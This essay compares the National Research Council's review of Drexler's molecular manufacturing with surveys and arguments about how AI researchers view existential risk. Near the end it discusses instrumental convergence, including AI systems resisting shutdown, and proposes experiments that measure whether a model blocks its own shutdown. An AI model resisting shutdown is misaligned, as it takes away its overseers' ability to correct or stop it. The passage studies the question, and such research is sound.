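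The committee then tried to agree on terms and mostly failed. Ari Requicha, a roboticist at the University of Southern California and one of four invited speakers, criticized the NNI's size-based definition as both too broad, because it included thin films, and too narrow, because it excluded the placing of individual atoms, as in IBM's xenon logo. He also said the NNI's grant panels were "extremely conservative", so researchers who wanted to take risks had to go to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Committee member Harry Lipsitt asked how the National Science Foundation would handle a proposal so radical that no qualified reviewer existed. The committee discussed obtaining the proposals that agencies had rejected, which could have shown whether reviewers had turned down good work on molecular manufacturing or had received very little.

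Chris Phoenix asked the committee to give molecular manufacturing the same respect as quantum computing, since in his view neither had progressed beyond toy demonstrations. An anonymous reader of Keiper's report objected that researchers had already run quantum algorithms on real hardware, while nobody had carried out one basic step of mechanosynthesis with the molecular tools described in *Nanosystems*, or even proposed an experimental programme to attempt it.

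### What the committee found

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) reviews the whole NNI and covers self-assembly in its fifth chapter. The committee answered the Act's question within a few paragraphs, concluding that self-assembly was feasible for making materials and simple devices. A material is undifferentiated, like a lump of brass, while a device has parts with different functions, like a brass door lock. The committee then "elected to address in addition a broader question", whether manufacturing systems could build complex products from many components with molecular precision, which in effect restored part of the House's question.

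Errors led them there. In self-assembly, the parts find their places through random thermal motion, and sometimes a wrong part sticks. If the system settles to equilibrium, the ratio of wrong to right attachments is roughly

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}} \approx e^{-\Delta E/k_B T}$$

where Δ*E* is how much more strongly the right part binds. At room temperature, one error in 1,000 requires a difference of about 17 kilojoules per mole, and one in a million requires about 34. Cooling the mixture would reduce the errors, but the committee noted that it soon makes assembly too slow. Using only a few kinds of very distinct parts would also help, but that restricts what the process can make.

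If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that a product of *n* steps has no errors is

$$Y = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

A process with 10,000 steps and one error per 1,000 steps yields about one good product in 20,000. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the yield to 99 per cent, but at that rate a product that takes a million steps comes out perfect only 37 per cent of the time. The committee concluded that for sufficiently complex products the yield of simple self-assembly "will become negligible".

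This counts against relying on self-assembly alone and in favour of guiding it in some way. The committee listed two remedies that factories and cells both use. One is to restrict how the parts can move, so that fewer wrong combinations are possible. Mechanosynthesis works on the same principle. The other is to sort the parts at each stage and pass on only the good ones. A process that tests parts made in 10,000 steps and discards the faulty 1 per cent can still make large products, as long as the test can detect a single misplaced group of atoms.

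A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If Drexler's factory placed each atom in one step, even an error rate of one in 10¹² would leave about 50 trillion mistakes in the product. The factory would have to catch them, or its designers would have to make parts that still work with an atom out of place.

The committee was less convinced than Drexler had hoped that machines could reach such rates, but it did not reject the idea as fully as Smalley had. It wrote that Drexler's arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge". But they were what *Nanosystems* itself calls a theoretical analysis of devices that nobody can yet build, and this put the work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering. The committee compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel and to contemporary studies of space elevators. The comparison leaves open whether the machines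 could be built, since rockets reached space within about 40 years but nobody has built a space elevator.

The committee found feasibility hard to judge because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated experimentally. It had some evidence that scanning tips could control individual bonds. One team had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Joseph Lyding's group at Illinois had covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and removed chosen atoms with a current from the tip, leaving a pattern that survived at room temperature. Australian researchers then used that method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. Given such results, the committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom, but it described "a vast gulf" between these slow experiments and factory production.

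The National Research Council committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that molecular manufacturing systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the same was true of the best research paths towards them. A computer model may show that a structure would be stable, but it does not show how to make it, and the committee said that Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. It advised funding researchers who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". In the summary, the committee added that it knew of no verifiable experimental results that would support a reliable prediction.

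Tinker had been partly right. Even a committee that wanted to judge feasibility could not do so on paper, and it would probably have given the same answer to the House's request for a consensus and a timetable. But the House had also asked for the main barriers, a survey of relevant research and an agenda. On these, the committee offered only general advice, such as choosing critical early experiments and proof-of-principle studies. If the mandate had required a list of experiments, the agencies might have had something to fund.

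### Two ways to quote one chapter

Drexler summarised the chapter on his blog, and Keiper reproduced the summary in The New Atlantis. According to Drexler, the committee found that his analysis rested on accepted science and addressed the major technical questions, that only experiments could answer them reliably, and that "Research in this direction deserves support." Keiper called this summary fair. Most of it is, but the claim about support is more generous than the original, because the committee tied funding to researchers' ability to produce demonstrations, which the field lacked in 2006.

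A sceptic could quote the same pages against molecular manufacturing, because they report that key steps had not been demonstrated, that there was no research plan, and that most nanoscale scientists thought it too early to predict what such systems could do. Neither side could honestly cite the committee as having decided whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The chapter does not support Smalley's "never", but it also treats as unknown what Drexler had told him systems engineering could already establish.

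### Money and experiments after 2006

In 2007 Battelle, a non-profit that manages several national laboratories, and the Foresight Institute published a roadmap for "productive nanosystems", to which Drexler contributed. It partly supplied the missing plan. It started from methods that already gave control over every atom, such as designed proteins, folded DNA and scanning tips, and left diamond machinery for much later.

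In January 2010 Keiper complained in the *Wall Street Journal* that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" that the committee had recommended. This was not literally true. In the 1990s, before the NNI existed, researchers at NASA's Ames centre had simulated molecular gears made from carbon nanotubes. From 2008 DARPA supported a group led by Zyvex, a Texas company whose founder had set out to build an assembler, to turn Lyding's hydrogen method into a way of making things. Richard Jones replied to Keiper that the NNI had "no doubt" paid for some of the work on chemical reactions under a microscope tip, though he thought the method had proved harder and less useful than people expected. The Department of Energy's manufacturing office held a workshop on "atomically precise manufacturing" in 2015 and later funded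 projects in the field.

Keiper's complaint is much fairer if narrowed to the fact that, by early 2010, no American agency had a sustained programme to test the reactions a nanofactory would depend on. Britain came closer in 2008, when its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council awarded Philip Moriarty about £1.7 million over five years, partly to test whether the reactions Freitas and Merkle had calculated would work on real diamond surfaces. His group used force alone to flip pairs of silicon atoms from one tilt to the other at a few degrees above absolute zero, but it did not build anything out of diamond.

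The clearest successes came from a team in Osaka, which in 2003 used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, by mechanical contact without any current. In 2008 the Osaka researchers swapped silicon atoms from the tip with tin atoms in a surface, at room temperature, and wrote the letters "Si" with about a dozen silicon atoms. An atom does not always stick to the tool that carries it, so Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem is not a universal barrier. But writing the letters took more than an hour, while Drexler's design calls for about a million operations a second from each device. The letters were also flat, whereas a gear or a bearing needs strong bonds in three dimensions.

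Work on mechanosynthesis continues on a small scale, some of it at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that has worked with Freitas and Merkle. As of late 2026 nobody has publicly demonstrated a nanofactory, or a machine that can build its own successor from simple molecules.

### The protein route

Progress has been far faster on the first step of Drexler's 1981 proposal, designing new proteins. He had argued that engineers could do this without first learning to predict how natural proteins fold. Researchers have made great progress on both problems. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design, and the other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures. In 2022, Baker's laboratory designed proteins that assemble themselves into an axle and a surrounding ring, much like the components Drexler had listed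 four decades earlier.

These designs show he was right that protein engineering was a practical place to start. They do little to answer Smalley's question about chemistry without water, because the proteins form and work in water. The 2022 machine also had no motor. Random collisions with water molecules moved the axle and ring between positions, as Jones would have expected, and its designers still had to find a way to make it turn in one direction.

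## Have AI researchers distanced themselves from existential risk in the same way?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy wanted to help grow the small new field of research on risks from advanced AI, and Luke Muehlhauser, a member of its staff, studied the history of other young fields for lessons. He chose the cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) partly because they resembled AI risk research at the time. Two of the fields, molecular nanotechnology (his name for Drexler's programme) and cryonics, had barely grown in decades. Cryonics preserves people at low temperature when medicine can no longer help them, in the hope that later doctors will revive them.

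Muehlhauser noticed three patterns in both fields. Advocates courted a popular audience before they had done much technical work, which irritated scientists in neighbouring fields, some of whom wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in a lot of money. Advocates also wrote dismissively about the chemists and cryobiologists they most needed to recruit. Scientists in the neighbouring fields then did boundary work to keep the advocates out. Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" whether any of this had slowed either field, and said that doubts about feasibility might explain everything.

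His detailed examples of exclusion all come from cryonics. According to a history by a cryonicist, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, asked sympathisers to resign from professional societies, changed the bylaws to keep out new sympathisers, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The nearest equivalents in nanotechnology are much milder. A trade association lobbied against a study, and a workshop included no futurists.

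Muehlhauser also mistakes the Act that President Bush signed in 2003 for the start of the NNI, and dates Drexler's exclusion to that year. This puts the launch in the same month as the published exchange between Drexler and Smalley, which makes it look as if Smalley's arguments decided what the programme would fund. A less accurate version on internet forums claims that Clinton handed out $500 million in 1990, when he was still governor of Arkansas, and that materials scientists renamed their work "nanotechnology" to take the money from its rightful owners. But Drexler's circle had no federal grants to lose, and an American budget fight cannot explain why nobody in Europe or Japan built an assembler either.

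By 2018 Drexler was working on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk he gave in London that year, Drexler (2018) said that for years "one couldn't talk about advanced AI" but could talk about nanotechnology, and that now one could talk about AI but not nanotechnology. He was speaking at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement had made AI risk one of its main causes, so his remark may not apply to ordinary computer science departments.

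People draw different lessons from the nanotechnology story. Drexler and his allies say established scientists denied a danger to protect their funding. On Muehlhauser's account, advocates may have helped cause their own exclusion. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gives reasons for a field to set remote possibilities aside. Applying these lessons to AI assumes that AI researchers have distanced themselves from existential risk, an assumption that surveys can partly test.

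### What AI researchers believe

The largest survey seems to show that AI researchers have distanced themselves from existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London questionnaire that drew 4,260 usable responses from almost 100,000 invitations in the summer of 2024. It included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4 per cent named existential risk and 4.0 per cent named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, writes, "Our survey suggests not".

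A survey by the research group AI Impacts seems to show the opposite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. The group asked many of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher who gives AI a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, and is certain that it will flood the internet with lies, may well name the lies as the main worry. People answering an open question with room for one answer give what comes to mind first, while people asked for a probability give a number even if they had never considered the matter. The most common worry in the London survey accounted for only about one answer in ten, so 3.4 per cent is a low share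 but hardly shows that researchers dismiss existential risk.

Smaller changes in wording matter too. AI Impacts used three versions of its extinction question and showed each respondent only one.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
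| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more probable of the two:

$$P(\text{extinction through loss of control}) \le P(\text{extinction through AI advances})$$

Yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher figures. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the catastrophe easier to believe, though no individual was inconsistent. The paper cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The choice of respondents matters as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per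 cent.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked respondents to assume that someone will build a machine that outperforms people at every task. That assumption does not account for the result, because 38 per cent of respondents gave a chance of 10 per cent or more to extremely bad outcomes on the question that included it, compared with between 41 and 51 per cent who gave such a chance to extinction on the three questions that left it out. His broader complaint is harder to answer, since few respondents can have done a careful risk analysis before giving a number. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied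 that it is worth knowing whether most researchers think the risk is real, and that they should be asked in at least one survey.

Many researchers also don't know the argument they are judging. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never encountered it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of the term at all, but its table contradicts this.) People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The causation may also run the other way, since people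 who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Of the experts surveyed, 77 per cent, including most of those who worked in universities and industry, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

None of this is boundary work, because a computer scientist who worries more about misinformation than extinction has not declared anyone's research unscientific. One AI Impacts result comes closer. Of those who answered, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, under a definition whose examples included work on long-term existential risks as well as less contentious work, such as making models easier to interpret. Opinion surveys can't show exclusion. That would require records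 of rejected papers, grant proposals and job applications, like the rejected proposals that the National Research Council's committee talked of obtaining in 2005.

### Denial to protect funding

This lesson applies to AI only if the people with the most money at stake deny the danger, and do so with more confidence than the evidence allows. Smalley claimed more than the evidence allowed when he called assemblers impossible, although he had raised his objections before there was an NNI to protect.

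The leading AI developers do not meet the first. Their current and former staff have spoken about the risks of AI in a way that no NNI official ever spoke about grey goo. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) described as a warning about imminent risks. That November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, without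 specifying a period.

The incentives differ because the two fields were selling different things. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* points out that nanoscale science could do without the image of the assembler. Researchers went on to make quantum dots for screens and lipid particles for vaccines, and companies often sold the results without using the word "nanotechnology". The essay argues that AI can't drop its founding idea in this way, because its founders put the claim that machines can think into the field's name. The same reasoning applies to danger. Smalley could dismiss the threat of runaway assemblers by denying that assemblers were possible, without harming chemistry. An AI company that denied its systems could become very powerful would make its own product less appealing.

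A financial interest can therefore encourage warnings as well as denials, since a warning also advertises the technology's power. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in a technology, and complain that a few technology leaders dominate the debate. That is a reason to discount what executives say about probabilities, but the comparison with nanotechnology still fails because it requires executives to deny the risk, and they are warning about it.

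The companies' own warnings contain a closer parallel. In his January essay Amodei also cautioned against "doomerism", which he used to mean, among other things, thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. In 1991 a critic had similarly called Drexler's subject "nanoreligion". Amodei, however, objected only to one way of worrying about catastrophe and was still worried about it himself. A chief executive who says this publicly could still sideline employees who press the point too hard, so public statements are weak evidence of how companies treat dissenting staff.

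### Provoking one's own exclusion

Drexler gave some support to Muehlhauser's diagnosis. In 2004 he complained in Times Higher Education that talk of runaway replicators, the "grey goo" he had introduced to the public, had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from research paths and strategic competition. The order of his publications fits the diagnosis less well, because his first technical paper came five years before *Engines of Creation*, although the detailed engineering came six years after it.

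Some AI researchers are also irritated by talk of existential risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted answering the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that "vague, hyped-up notions" of extinction serve as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Field's study also found a difference in training like the one between Drexler's engineers and the chemists. The safety researchers in the sample knew more than the others about the theory of advanced AI and somewhat less about everyday machine learning.

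Field also ran a small experiment on whether alarm repels experts. Each participant read one of four passages: Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the essay that had frightened nanotechnologists in 2000; an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and a news story that did not mention extinction. Participants liked Russell's excerpt best, and some strongly disliked what they read. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another likened the reasoning to that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. But none of the passages changed opinions by a reliable amount in either direction. With only 87 people spread over four passages, the experiment may have missed any effect that wasn't large.

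AI safety research is not short of money or posts, as it would be if the irritation had led to exclusion on the scale of cryonics. Philanthropists kept molecular nanotechnology and cryonics alive, and they have been important to AI risk research too. Open Philanthropy, for example, helped fund AI Impacts. But AI companies now also employ alignment researchers. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, described the possibility of extinction as having moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate". Advocates of AI safety made many of the mistakes on Muehlhauser's list, above all stirring popular alarm, but their field grew anyway. This is evidence that publicity alone is not enough to cause exclusion, and it makes his caveat about feasibility look more important.

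### Setting speculation aside

Perhaps the chemists were right to ignore Drexler, and AI researchers would be right to ignore talk of extinction. Nordmann (2007) makes the best case for this in *If and Then*. He describes a sleight of hand in which a writer introduces a remote possibility with an "if", then moves to a "then" that demands attention now, as though the possibility had become a fact. One of his examples is the claim that if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, society must prepare for an age of global abundance. Another is that if machines come to act more independently, lawmakers must adjust the criminal code to hold them responsible.

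Nordmann objects that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that people who devote it to incredible futures neglect current technologies. He also distinguishes physical possibility, or what the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, or what people can build. *Nanosystems* was mostly about physical possibility. He contrasts incredible futures with global warming, where the public and politicians satisfied themselves that the trend was real before they debated what to do about it.

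The argument depends on telling which futures are incredible, and Nordmann's own examples show how hard that is. Almost 20 years later, nobody has built a nanofactory. But he also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that it was important to consider that human-level AI might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as a reason for concern, and asking people to study the consequences of something that "remains incredible". Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Dismissing advanced AI along with the nanofactory, and waiting on both, would have left little time to prepare for advanced AI.

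His point about scarcity is harder to test. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar recommendation for AI, that researchers and policymakers should work on present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Yet individual researchers seem able to worry about both. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and most also gave extremely bad long-run outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Budgets and parliamentary time may be harder to divide. Even if they are, a small chance of an enormous loss may deserve a share of them, provided the estimate is based on more than the lack of a disproof.

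Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as it makes clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would call it exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. Under that rule, a subject's status can change as evidence comes in, and the status of AI has begun to change. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that when AI was rudimentary, people reasoned from an abstract model of a rational agent pursuing a goal because they had nothing else. Now they could look at how developers build AI systems and what the systems do, and he thought this changed many of the old questions without removing most of them.

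The National Research Council had asked for experiments that link to the abstract models of molecular manufacturing, and had found almost none. AI researchers can run experiments of that kind. For example, the theory of instrumental convergence predicts that capable systems will resist being switched off. Researchers can test this by giving a current model a goal and the means to block its own shutdown, then recording how often it does so. Either result is evidence about an existing system, although compliance would prove little about a far more capable successor, and resistance would not prove that the successor will kill anyone.
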